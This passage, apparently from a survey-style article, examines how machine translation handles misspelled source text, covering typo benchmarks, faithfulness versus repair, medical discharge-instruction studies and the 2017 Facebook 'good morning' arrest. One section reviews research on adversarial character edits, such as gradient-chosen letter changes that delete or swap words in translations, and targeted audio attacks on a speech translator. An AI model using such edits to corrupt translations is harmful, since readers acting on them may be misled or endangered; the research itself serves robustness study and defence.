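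On multiple-choice exam questions, typos alone had little effect on ChatGPT-5.2. It answered 85.7 percent correctly without typos, 84.9 percent with typos in a tenth of the words and 80.8 percent with typos in 70 percent of them. Beginners' English did more damage, lowering the average to 70.4 percent, and adding the heaviest typos brought it down to 66.0 percent. The two separate losses add up to 20.2 points and the combined loss was 19.7, so in this test the typos were about as harmful in beginners' English as in standard English. (Liu and colleagues report a much stronger interaction for this model, but it doesn't follow from the scores they give.)

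In other tests, which used conversations of several turns, ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek by contrast lost more from the combination than expected from the separate losses. Typos also made the models worse at following instructions. ChatGPT-5.2 met 78.4 percent of a set of checkable requirements when the instructions were clean and 52.9 percent at the highest typo rate. Schmidtová and colleagues saw a similar effect in translation.

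The exam results suggest that recent models can understand most misspelled English. They don't show how well the same models would translate it, because a model that is translating has to account for the whole sentence and has no answer options to choose from.

### Languages with little training text

The Armenian and Georgian results suggest that misspellings do more harm in languages with little training text. Evidence from the languages with the least training text is limited and easy to misread, as one recent experiment shows. Lopo, Sari and Herwanto (2026), in *Lius*, trained a model to translate from Indonesian into Kupang Malay, a creole of western Timor with an estimated 5.3 million speakers. They tested it on source text with typos, missing words and shuffled words, and describe the loss in quality as relatively small.

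The typos in this test were in Indonesian, which has much more text available than Kupang Malay, so the experiment doesn't show how a system would handle misspelled Kupang Malay. The translations were also poor even without typos. The best version of Lius reached about 13 BLEU points on clean text, which leaves little room for a large drop.

Even in a better experiment, it could be hard to tell whether an unusual spelling in Kupang Malay is a mistake, because the language has no widely recognised written standard. Native speakers who rated the translations also agreed with one another only slightly.

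### Should a translation repair the mistake?

Peters and Martins calculate their slopes by comparing each translation with a reference for the clean text, so a system scores best if it silently corrects the writer's errors. Many researchers take this goal for granted. Nishimwe and colleagues cite Bolding and colleagues (2023), who said explicitly that a good system should translate noisy text into clean text and used GPT-4 to remove the noise from MTNT's reference translations.

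Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Ungrammatical Translations*, argue that correcting the input isn't always what the user needs. A language learner may want a translation that shows the mistake. A poet may have chosen a strange word order for its rhythm. And a system that always prefers the usual reading might translate "the man bit the dog" as if the dog had bitten the man.

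In one study, researchers tested word order rather than spelling. They reordered English sentences in 16 ways and had systems of the time translate them into seven languages. They compared each result with the normal reference translation, to measure repair, and with a reference reordered in the same way, to measure faithfulness. The systems strongly tended to repair the word order.

Misspellings are harder to reproduce in a reference translation than shuffled word order. One can shuffle the words of a French reference just as one shuffled the English source, but swapping the third and fourth letters of a French word doesn't usefully reproduce an English typo. A translator who wants to keep the error has to invent a new one in French.

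In practice, translators mostly don't try. Nishimwe and colleagues compared the guidelines behind four collections of translated social media posts, working out some of the rules from the translations where the guidelines were silent:

| Feature of the post | RoCS-MT | FooTweets | MMTC | PFSMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Repeated letters ("niceeee") | Correct | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent |
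| Capitals for emphasis | Correct | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent |
| Abbreviations ("u") | Write out | Write out | Write out | Find an equivalent |
| Acronyms ("TBH") | Write out | Write out | Find an equivalent | Find an equivalent |

All four agree that a translator should correct ordinary spelling mistakes such as "cryign", but they disagree about spellings that the writer may have chosen. In FooTweets, a collection of football tweets for studying sentiment, the German reference keeps an English writer's "Merica". Gemma, given no special instructions, replaced it with the German for "America".

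It is often unclear whether a misspelling is accidental or deliberate. In the plea to Thomas, the writer also misspelled "heureux" ("happy") as "heureus". The reference translation spells "happy" correctly but renders "stoplé" as "plizz", as if the first misspelling were an accident and the second a matter of style, though nothing in the post confirms this.

These choices affect scores. When Nishimwe and colleagues told Gemma to follow the rules of RoCS-MT, its COMET score on that collection rose by only 0.21 points, because it already tended to correct everything. Instructions based on the other three collections' rules lowered that score. On MMTC, instructions raised Gemma's score by up to about 9 points, mostly because it stopped leaving out the user names at the start of tweets. Whether a system matches the reference's style can therefore change its score more than an ordinary number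 of typos would lower GPT-3.5's.

Asking for a particular style doesn't always work either. The instructions to correct spelling and to preserve repeated letters can conflict, and Gemma sometimes repeated a letter endlessly as a result. The instructions also didn't help with words Gemma had misunderstood, such as "stoplé", which it still translated as "stopped".

Peters and Martins measured their Twitter results with COMETKiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation and is less sensitive to style. Nishimwe and colleagues found that its scores were about equal for most of the styles but generally lowest for translations made under PFSMB's rules, which preserve the most informality. Some of the apparent drop in quality on uncorrected tweets may therefore come from systems correctly preserving informal language.

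## How does a spelling mistake differ from a deliberate attack?

Nearly all the misspellings described so far were accidents or a program's random imitations of them. An attacker can type the same wrong letters, but chooses them for their effect on the translation. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, give several reasons why someone might do this. Making a system drop "not" or "kidding" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A writer might also want to keep sensitive information from being translated, which needn't be malicious. Some wrong translations are far more dangerous than others. Translating "good morning" as "attack them" may lead somebody to call the police, while "fish bicycle" would only puzzle the reader.

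### Typists and attackers

Researchers sort attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send in text and read the translations. A person who makes a typo has neither advantage:

| | Typist | Attacker using a public service | Attacker with a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | To be understood | To cause a wrong translation | To cause a wrong translation |
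| Knowledge of the model | None | Its translations | Its translations and parameters |
| Attempts | Usually one | As many as the service allows | As many as there is computer time for |
| Choice of error | Left to fingers and memory | Any error that turns out to work | Any error that the parameters point to |

White-box attacks are realistic against systems such as OPUS-MT, which anyone can download. Outsiders can normally attack a commercial service only as a black box.

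A small example shows how much the number of attempts matters. Suppose a typist swaps two neighbouring letters in one word of a 20-word sentence, leaving that word's first and last letters in place. If every word has five letters, each allows two such swaps ("noise" can become "niose" or "nosie"), so the sentence allows 40. Suppose also that one of the 40 makes the translation disastrously wrong and the other 39 do no harm.

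A typist who makes one of the 40 possible swaps at random has a 1/40, or 2.5 percent, chance of hitting the disastrous one. An attacker who can test all 40 always finds it. If the service allows only $k$ attempts, the attacker's chance is $k/40$, so ten attempts give a 25 percent chance.

Suppose instead that two of the 40 swaps are disastrous and the developers fix one. The typist's risk falls from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, but an attacker who can test all 40 still succeeds every time. Making failures rarer therefore reduces typists' risk proportionally, but developers must fix every disastrous swap to stop an attacker who can test them all.

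Real typists make some of the 40 swaps more often than others, so the true risk depends on how often they make the disastrous one. The attacker's task is also harder than the example suggests, because recognising a disastrous translation takes knowledge of the target language or a program that scores the output.

The typist's low risk applies to one sentence, and a popular service translates a great many. Suppose that one misspelled sentence in 10,000 fails disastrously. A service that receives a million misspelled sentences a day will then produce about 100 disasters a day without any attacker. For a person who submits ten misspelled sentences a day, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is

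$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{3650} \approx 0.31$$

The failure rate here is invented but plausible. Guerreiro and colleagues found collapse rates of 6 to 30 in 10,000 for languages with little training text.

Accidental spelling mistakes occur in whatever people happen to be writing, most of which is unimportant, whereas an attacker chooses both the sentence and the error. A hundred accidental mistranslations a day could easily do less harm than one that an attacker causes in a carefully chosen message, though they could also do more.

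### When the model's own numbers pick the error

Testing every possibility soon becomes impractical. The 20-word sentence allows 40 single swaps, 760 ways to make one swap in each of two words, and 9,120 ways to do it in three. An attacker with a copy of the model can avoid testing them all.

During training, a network repeatedly calculates how its error would change if each of its parameters changed slightly. An attacker can run much the same calculation on the letters of the source text to estimate roughly how much every possible letter change would hurt the translation, without testing each one. Researchers call these estimates gradients. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced one letter in every word of their German test sentences, the estimated and actual damage had a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

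They attacked a system of the same design as charCNN, which Belinkov and Bisk had tested, and used the same collection of TED talks. In one experiment, the aim was simply to do as much damage as possible with one edit per word. They compared edits chosen with gradients to random ones, which amount to a very clumsy typist. These are the BLEU scores for translation into English:

| Edit to each word | French, random | French, chosen | German, random | German, chosen | Czech, random | Czech, chosen |
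|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter | 6.98 | 4.27 | 6.87 | 4.50 | 6.09 | 4.31 |
| Insert a letter | 4.85 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 3.91 | 5.86 | 4.66 |
| Delete a letter | 5.86 | 4.99 | 5.73 | 5.63 | 6.62 | 6.30 |
| Swap two letters | 5.20 | 4.87 | 4.74 | 4.94 | 5.82 | 6.05 |

On clean text, the system scored about 38 for French, 32 for German and 26 for Czech. Random edits did nearly as much damage as deliberately chosen ones, and slightly more for swaps in German and Czech. Choosing the edit mattered most for replacements, where the attacker can pick any letter of the alphabet.

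Attackers may have a larger advantage than this test could show. With an error in every word, this fragile system already translated so badly that a better attack could hardly do more damage. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that such a test is a poor way to compare attacks, and they gave their programs more specific goals.

The goal of one attack was to remove a particular word from the translation. A program that made random edits until it succeeded changed an average of 7.7 characters in French sentences, 6.5 in German and 5.3 in Czech. A program that used gradients to choose its edits changed an average of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.5. It queried the model between 1,200 and 2,300 times, compared with between 6,100 and 8,900 for the random program. The two programs still took about equally long, because gradients take time to calculate and sort.

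Fewer than two wrong characters in a sentence is well within the range of ordinary typing errors. A typo could therefore remove a word from a translation, as the program did, but the typist would have to be unlucky enough to change the right characters.

A harder goal was to replace a word in the translation with another one. In one example, the source sentence introduces Bob Childs as a violin maker and psychotherapist. The system already translated the clean sentence poorly, as "a wizard maker and a therapist's therapist". When the program changed "Psychotherapeut" to "Psy6hothearpeiut", the system translated it as "psychopath". That attack aimed for the word the system ranked second most likely at that point. When the program aimed for the hundredth most likely word instead, it succeeded less than a tenth as often.

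These edits look much less like accidents. A typist seldom puts a 6 in the middle of a word and makes several other mistakes in it. In another example, the program changed "Wettbewerb" ("competition") to "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" to get "throwaway" into the translation. No German reader could recover the original word from that, so it is hardly reasonable to expect the system to translate it correctly.

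### Edits that change the meaning

Michel and colleagues criticised earlier work, including that of Ebrahimi and colleagues, for judging attacks only by the damage to the translation. By that measure, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as a successful attack because the translation would change completely, even though that change would be correct.

Requiring the source text to keep its meaning changes which attack looks strongest. Michel and colleagues let a program replace French words with any word in the vocabulary, and it changed the "why" in "Why do this?" to "construisant" ("building"). On the older type of network, such replacements lowered translation scores by 27 percent, more than letter swaps did. But they also damaged the source much more, so the sum of source similarity and score loss, which has to exceed 1, was only 1.01, compared with 1.08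 for swaps. Swaps were the only kind of edit for which this sum averaged above 1 in every test.

Misspellings that form another real word are the hard case. Ebrahimi and colleagues avoided them by forbidding any edit whose result was in the system's vocabulary. In their example, one wrong letter turns "nacht" ("night") into "nackt" ("naked"), so it isn't surprising if the system writes "nude". Michel and colleagues' letter-swapping program had the same restriction.

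A blanket ban is stricter than the principle behind it, though it's convenient for an experiment. Someone who ends a message with "Gute Nackt" obviously means "Gute Nacht" ("Good night"), and a system that translates it as "Good naked" has failed. But if a nurse means to write "The patient may now eat" and types "The patient may not eat", no reader could detect the mistake from the sentence alone, because both sentences are natural. A translation that keeps the "not" is correct, however serious the result. That misspelling isn't an adversarial input by Michel and colleagues' test, and making the translation system more robust wouldn't help.

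Automatic scores can't capture this distinction. Michel and colleagues chose the chrF score because it agreed best with human ratings. Of the French sentence pairs that people judged essentially equal in meaning, 90 percent scored above 0.78. By the same formula, the nurse's two sentences score about 0.81 because only one letter differs. "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", a misspelling of "C'était en Juillet 1969" ("It was in July 1969"), scored only 0.54, though any French reader would understand it.

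That sentence also shows that the score can fail when applied to translations. The system translated the misspelled version as "This is. in 1969.", omitting the month, yet the chrF score was no lower than for its translation of the correct sentence. Such errors can have little effect on an average over thousands of sentences, but someone has to read a single translation to judge it reliably.

Attack experiments ban misspellings that form another real word, but collections of natural errors include them, such as the confusion of German "sieht" ("sees") and "zieht" ("pulls"). Part of the drop in translation quality that researchers measure on natural errors may therefore come from text whose intended meaning nobody could recover.

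### Does protection against one help against the other?

Developers can train a system on misspelled text to make it more tolerant. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with several kinds of error and tested each system on all of them. The table gives the systems' BLEU scores for French. "Random edits" and "chosen edits" are the four edits described above, mixed in roughly the proportions people make them, and "scrambled" means that all of a word's letters are in random order.

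| Errors in the training text | Clean | Natural errors | Neighbouring key | Random edits | Chosen edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Natural errors | 26.35 | 33.23 | 11.16 | 8.28 | 6.65 |
| Natural, neighbouring key, scrambled | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 12.05 | 7.08 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
| Chosen edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
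| Chosen edits, natural, scrambled | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Training on accidental errors barely helped against deliberate attacks. Belinkov and Bisk had found that a mixture of natural errors, keyboard slips and scrambled words worked best. Training on that mixture made the system good at handling all three, but its score on deliberately chosen edits rose only from 5.36 to 7.08. Results for German and Czech were similar.

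Protection carried over better in the other direction, from deliberately chosen edits to accidental errors. Training on chosen edits raised the score on keyboard slips from 12.12 to 31.18, almost as high as training on keyboard slips did, and lowered the score on clean text only slightly. The gain on natural errors was much smaller, from 19.17 to 23.65. A system trained on natural errors scored 33.23 on them.

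An attack program restricted to single replacements, insertions, deletions and swaps of letters cannot produce every error people make. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that these edits could produce only 70 percent of the natural errors in French, 80 percent in German and 64 percent in Czech. The rest include many wrong verb endings. This is probably one reason that only the system trained on both attacks and natural errors did well on every test.

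The system trained on random edits shows most clearly what an attacker gains by choosing which edits to make. Its French scores under random and chosen edits were 19 points apart, compared with only 1.5 points without that training, because it translated text with random errors well and chosen edits could therefore lower its score much further. The 19-point gap is somewhat inflated because Ebrahimi and colleagues added the chosen edits to text that already contained random ones, so many words had two errors instead of one.

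Current systems also tolerate random misspellings fairly well. If they resemble the trained system in this respect, their good scores on typos are weak evidence that they would withstand an attack.

Training on attacks has its own limits. The chosen edits in this experiment came from a quick method that picks an edit for every word at once, and a slower search that makes one edit at a time can find better ones. The edits must also preserve the meaning of the source. Michel and colleagues found that training on letter swaps cut the loss from later swap attacks on French from 23.6 to 15.7 percent. Training on free replacements raised the loss slightly, to 25.7 percent. It also lowered quality on clean text, presumably because the system had learned to translate one sentence as if it were another.

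### Attacks on newer systems

An attack program can also improve by trial and error. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success, to find alterations that lower a chosen score such as BLEU. They tested the method on a transformer and an older type of network, and report that the altered sentences kept their meaning. They wanted to help developers find and repair a system's weak points before users run into them.

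The systems in all of these experiments were small by current standards. The 2025 paper *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* describes attacks on a more modern one, Seamless Large, which translates speech. By altering the audio, the researchers could push the output towards a translation of their choice in any target language. Their success depended on the target language but hardly on the spoken one, which they attribute to such models converting all input languages into one shared internal representation.

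Sound is easier to tamper with than text because, as with images, an attacker can make changes too small to notice. The speech result therefore shows that a large modern translation model can be vulnerable to targeted attack, but it does not show how many misspellings would have the same effect.

Large language models may also be harder to attack reliably, because their output is often partly random and the same source text can produce different translations. In Guerreiro and colleagues' test, most of ChatGPT's collapses disappeared on a second attempt. An attacker who found a disastrous misspelling couldn't be sure it would work when the victim translated the text.

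### Is a typo "adversarial"?

Belinkov and Bisk describe their misspelled sentences as adversarial examples, although a program inserted the errors without consulting the translation systems and many of the errors came from real people. They also regard training on such text as a form of adversarial training. In this usage, an input is adversarial because of its effect. Ebrahimi and colleagues follow this usage far enough to call a program that makes random edits a "black-box adversary".

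Michel and colleagues define an attack as a change to the input that maximises an adversarial aim, such as mistranslation. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same definition and treats such attacks as one kind of distributional shift, a difference between the text a model was trained on and the text it is used on. The move from formal writing to social media is another kind, and ordinary typos fit more naturally in that category.

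The term "adversarial example" isn't always used consistently, even within a single document. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, separates failures that an attacker causes from those that nobody intends. It defines an adversarial example as an input from "a malicious entity" intended to mislead the system, but its list of unintended failures includes "natural adversarial examples", which involve no attacker.

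Siva Kumar and colleagues distinguish deliberate attacks on machine learning systems from unintended failures. Their example of an attack on translation is manipulating characters to suppress a word, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did in an experiment. An accidental misspelling would fit best under "common corruption", the unintended failure to cope with everyday disturbances, although all their examples of it are images, such as tilted or noisy ones. It fits their general definition of an unintended failure less well, because they describe the outcome as "formally correct but completely unsafe", and a garbled translation isn't formally correct.

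Microsoft changed its procedures for developing secure software to match the classification. Security teams deal with attacks, while accidental failures are more a matter of testing and quality. But in a single case, it may be impossible to tell the two apart. Siva Kumar and colleagues note that an attacker who alters an input doesn't break any traditional rule of access, and the word "nosie" alone doesn't show whether someone mistyped it or misspelled it on purpose.

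The broader usage of "adversarial example", which includes accidental misspellings, can mislead readers about how much damage an attacker could do. "Vulnerable to adversarial examples" suggests that someone looked for the worst case, but Belinkov and Bisk measured average damage from errors that nobody had selected for harm. A determined attacker could do more damage than their scores show. The narrower usage, which covers only deliberate attacks, can also mislead developers into thinking that a system is safe if nobody is trying to attack it.

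### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act separates errors from attacks much as Siva Kumar and colleagues do. Article 15(4) (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those arising from interaction with people, a description that fits a user's typo well.

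Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, it calls for measures against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act therefore uses "adversarial" in the narrow sense, which excludes typos because they are not designed to cause mistakes.

Legal researchers read Article 15 the same way. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) lists the two paragraphs as separate duties, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses adversarial and non-adversarial robustness separately. Little protection carried over in Ebrahimi and colleagues' tests, so a provider couldn't safely use evidence about typos to show resistance to attacks. The article doesn't specify how many misspellings a system must withstand. It leaves the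 Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

Most translation tools probably have neither duty, because translation as such isn't on the list of high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under other EU laws, or because it has a listed use within certain areas. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* lists areas including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. A phone app for translating menus doesn't fall within any of the areas.

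A translation system built into software for deciding asylum claims is a less certain case. The Act, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Translating a letter before an official reads it might qualify. But the official may know the letter only through its translation, so a mistake could influence the decision.

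The Commission's draft says that the exemption needs to be read narrowly, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Commission publishes draft guidance on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The duties don't apply yet, and Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

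The large language models behind some translation tools may come under a different part of the Act. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to do adversarial testing for large-scale ("systemic") risks. A mistranslated typo would hardly count as one, so a model could complete that testing without anyone checking how it translates misspelled text.

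## Has a misspelled source text led to harm?

Misspelled source text has probably led to harm, since so many people translate misspelled messages that even rare failures add up, but a well-documented case is hard to find. Researchers have mostly measured potential harm, by judging whether a wrong translation could hurt someone who acted on it, and the best evidence of this comes from hospitals. The best-known case of actual harm, an arrest in 2017, apparently didn't involve a misspelling.

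### Hospital instructions in Google Translate

Clinicians often type a few sentences for patients leaving an emergency department about their diagnosis, their medicines and when to come back. In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) took 100 sets of these instructions, deliberately including many with medication changes. They used Google Translate to translate all 647 sentences into Spanish and Chinese, and had bilingual translators turn the results back into English. Two clinicians judged whether each sentence still had the right content, and a third settled disagreements. A second translator checked the sentences judged inaccurate, in case the mistake came from the translation back into English.

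Google Translate got 594 sentences right in Spanish (92 percent) and 522 in Chinese (81 percent). Clinicians rated how much harm each wrong translation could do, and found that 15 of the Spanish translations and 50 of the Chinese ones could cause clinically significant or life-threatening harm.

The potentially harmful translations were 2 percent of all 647 sentences for Spanish and 8 percent for Chinese, or 28 and 40 percent of the inaccurate translations. Becker's Hospital Review mistakenly reported that 2 and 8 percent of the inaccurate translations could do harm, which would have meant one Spanish sentence and ten Chinese ones. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reported the figures correctly.

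*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) cites the figures as shares of instructions, which makes the risk to a patient look too small. Each patient gets a set of instructions, with six or seven sentences on average. As many as 15 of the 100 Spanish sets and 50 of the 100 Chinese sets could have contained at least one harmful sentence, depending on how those sentences were spread.

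### Were typing errors to blame?

According to Physician's Weekly, the potentially harmful translations were mostly due to grammar or typing errors in the original English. Becker's makes a similar claim about the translation errors in general. The paper says only that "some" errors arose this way, and its figures contradict "mostly". Khoong and colleagues marked 44 sentences as having unusual spelling or grammar. Subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for the other 603:

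| English sentences | Inaccurate in Spanish | Inaccurate in Chinese | Potentially harmful in Spanish | Potentially harmful in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 with spelling or grammar errors | 9 (20%) | 18 (41%) | 4 (9%) | 11 (25%) |
| 603 others | 44 (7%) | 107 (18%) | 11 (2%) | 39 (6%) |

So about a quarter of the potentially harmful translations came from sentences with such errors, 4 of 15 in Spanish and 11 of 50 in Chinese. Even that overstates the errors' contribution, because some of these sentences would have gone wrong anyway. At the rate of the other 603 sentences, one would expect

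$$44 \cdot \tfrac{11}{603} \approx 0.8 \quad \text{and} \quad 44 \cdot \tfrac{39}{603} \approx 2.8$$

harmful translations from the 44. That leaves about three in Spanish and eight in Chinese that the errors might explain.

The risk was still much higher for sentences that did contain an error. After Khoong and colleagues adjusted for other features, such as colloquial English, the odds of an inaccurate translation (the ratio of inaccurate translations to accurate ones) were 2.6 times as high for these sentences in both Spanish and Chinese. No other feature had a clear link to accuracy. The plausible ranges are wide, from 1.1 to 5.8 for Spanish and 1.3 to 5.0 for Chinese. The odds of potential harm were 3.1 times as high in Chinese. In Spanish, the link to harm disappeared after a similar adjustment, but there were only four cases.

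It's also unclear how much of this is about spelling, because the category includes grammar. The paper gives three examples from it, and only one contains a misspelling. A clinician who meant "low back strain" typed "low back stain", and Google Translate translated "stain" literally, as a patch in Spanish and a spot in Chinese. An English reader would have guessed the right word. The clinicians rated the mistake as clinically nonsignificant.

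The example they did consider potentially harmful was a list of three medicines, run together without punctuation but with every word spelled correctly. In the Spanish translation, the instructions for the lidocaine patches were to plug them in for 12 hours and turn them off for 12 hours. The Chinese translation omitted the name of one drug, Valium, and the instruction became "take 5 mg muscle spasm".

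The worst mistake in the paper came from an English instruction that contained no errors. Doctors say "Hold the kidney medicine" to tell a patient to stop taking it for now. Google Translate turned this into an instruction to keep the medicine in Spanish and to keep taking it in Chinese, and the clinicians rated both translations as life-threatening.

Khoong and colleagues don't report translating corrected copies of the 44 sentences, which would have isolated the effect of the errors. They also didn't follow any patients. A wrong instruction may cause no harm if a nurse has explained the right one aloud or a relative reads the English copy, so nobody can convert the 2 and 8 percent into a number of injuries.

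### Studies of newer systems

Google Translate has changed since 2019, and hospitals now also consider using large language models. But most of the newer studies don't look at errors in the English, so they can't show whether misspellings caused any of the mistakes they found.

The exception is *Accuracy of GPT vs Google Translate for Translation*, a conference poster by Khoong (2024) based on 50 real emergency instructions. OpenAI's GPT translated 94.6 percent accurately into Chinese, and Google Translate 89.5 percent. Google Translate's inaccurate translations were again associated with unusual grammar in the English. The poster reports no such link for GPT. GPT may have handled the errors better, or the 50 instructions may have contained too few errors to tell.

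The full comparison appears to be *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025), which Khoong co-authored. Both systems translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese but did less well in Russian. The potential for harm was 6 percent or less. Kong and colleagues don't mention errors in the English in their published summary.

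Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator on 34 instructions from a children's hospital, divided into 148 sections. They didn't examine the spelling of the English, and 27 of the 34 instructions came from templates, which leave little room for typos. In Spanish, 7 percent of the sections in Azure's translations had a mistake that could affect the patient's care, the same as for professional translators. Azure's rate was 41 percent in Vietnamese, 52 percent in Chinese and 92 percent in Somali, while the professionals' rates were between 13 and 20 percent.

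One of these mistakes turned a warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery into one about "changes in poetry". Taira and colleagues had found a similar error in an Armenian translation by Google, which advised patients to take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. Both English sentences were spelled correctly. Bizarre output therefore doesn't show that the writer made a typo, and in a language like Somali, the system had more serious problems than misspelled English.

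*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) used 20 real free-text instructions written by doctors at another children's hospital. The researchers measured the length and reading difficulty of the English but not its errors. ChatGPT-4o's translations were about as good as professional ones in Spanish and Bengali but much worse in Armenian, averaging 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for a professional's. When a professional edited ChatGPT's Armenian, the average rating rose to 3.9.

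American law already requires hospitals to have a human review machine translations when accuracy is essential, as Martos and colleagues explain. A reviewer who also reads the English could catch "stain" as well as "poetry", but none of these studies tested how often reviewers notice mistakes that began in the source text.

The evidence from two 2026 studies is no more direct. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) compared three systems on four discharge instructions. A doctor wrote the instructions for the study and colleagues revised them, so they probably contained few misspellings. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot made all the potentially harmful mistakes, which involved abbreviations and explanations of the diagnosis.

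In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 randomly chosen free-text instructions. They mention typing errors as a possible risk but didn't count them. Doctors and medical interpreters gave the translations average ratings between 4.8 and 5.0 out of 5. Only one translation was rated as low as 3, by a single reviewer who objected to the Spanish word for "concussion", a word the researchers judged acceptable.

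If errors were as common in these instructions as in the 2019 sample, about 44 sentences contained an error, and none led to a translation the reviewers considered substandard. That would be a clear improvement on Google Translate in 2019. However, this hospital's doctors may write more carefully, and a reviewer might give full marks to a faithful translation of "stain". The result also covers only Spanish, usually one of the easiest languages for these systems.

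### The "good morning" arrest

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man over a Facebook post. The post was a photo of him in front of a bulldozer at the West Bank settlement where he worked, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Euronews, citing the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*, reported that the police took this as a threat because attackers had used bulldozers before. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. The police questioned the man, realised their mistake and released him after a few hours.

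This machine translation did cause harm, and it matches the example of a dangerous mistranslation that Ebrahimi and colleagues used in their work on deliberate attacks. But the man doesn't seem to have misspelled anything, so the harm doesn't appear to have come from a single wrong letter, although *Haaretz* reported that the word could look like the verb "to hurt".

The most detailed discussion of the wording is in the readers' comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The usual Arabic for "good morning" is صباح الخير, and one reader assumed the man had mistyped it. Others looked at a picture of his post and saw a different expression, يصبحهم. It literally means "may He make them spend the morning", and it seems to be short for a common colloquial blessing, "may God make them spend the morning well".

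The readers had several theories about what went wrong:

- The system may have treated one letter as another and read the word as يذبحهم, "he will slaughter them". But Facebook's translations said "attack" and "hurt", which are milder.
- It may have ignored a letter and read يصبهم, which can mean "hurt them".
- It may have read the word correctly but chosen a rare meaning found in dictionaries, "to attack in the morning". One reader, who had never come across this meaning before, thought it a very strange choice for a program that works with probabilities.

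Some readers also suspected that the colloquial form was rare in the system's training text, which is compatible with all three theories. They asked Facebook about it on Twitter but got no reply at the time, and nobody on Language Log could confirm any of the explanations.

On this evidence, the caption contained no error, so it wasn't an accidental adversarial input as defined at the start. If either of the theories about letters is right, the system treated a correct but unfamiliar word as a misspelling and replaced it with a more familiar one, which would have been the right way to handle a real typo.

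The case does show how a misspelled word could get someone arrested. The system produced a clear but wrong translation of a word form it didn't handle well, as it might with an unusual spelling, and gave no sign of doubt. The bulldozer made the translation believable, and the police acted on it without asking anyone who could read the original.

### Asylum claims, courts and the police

*AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases*, a 2023 article from Context, describes asylum applications in which translation apps turned names into months, confused pronouns and got time frames wrong. The founder of Respond Crisis Translation, which translates such applications, said that one of its translators had found problems caused by machine translation in an estimated 40 percent of his Afghan cases. She warned that such errors can lead to unfounded rejections. The article doesn't trace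 any of these errors to a misspelling.

A story about a tourist in Lisbon comes closer, though the source is weak. *Русскоязычный турист заказал гранатовый сок в португальском кафе и оказался в полиции*, on the Russian news site Life.ru, retells a *Straits Times* report about a Russian speaker who wanted pomegranate juice. His translation app gave him "granada", Portuguese for "grenade". A waiter saw the word on his order and called the police, who handcuffed him, took him to the station and searched his hotel room before the matter was cleared up. The article attributes the error to the app and doesn't suggest that the man mistyped anything, though one extra letter could have caused it, because "pomegranate" is "granat" in Russian and "grenade" is "granata".

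No case has turned up in asylum, court or police work in which a misspelling was shown to be the cause. This is only weak evidence that no such cases exist, because the cause is hard to establish. An investigator would need the text exactly as typed, the translation the official read, and a translation of the corrected text by the same version of the same system. In the Facebook case, the caption and its translation were both public, but people could still only guess at the cause.

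## What makes a translation system tolerate misspellings?

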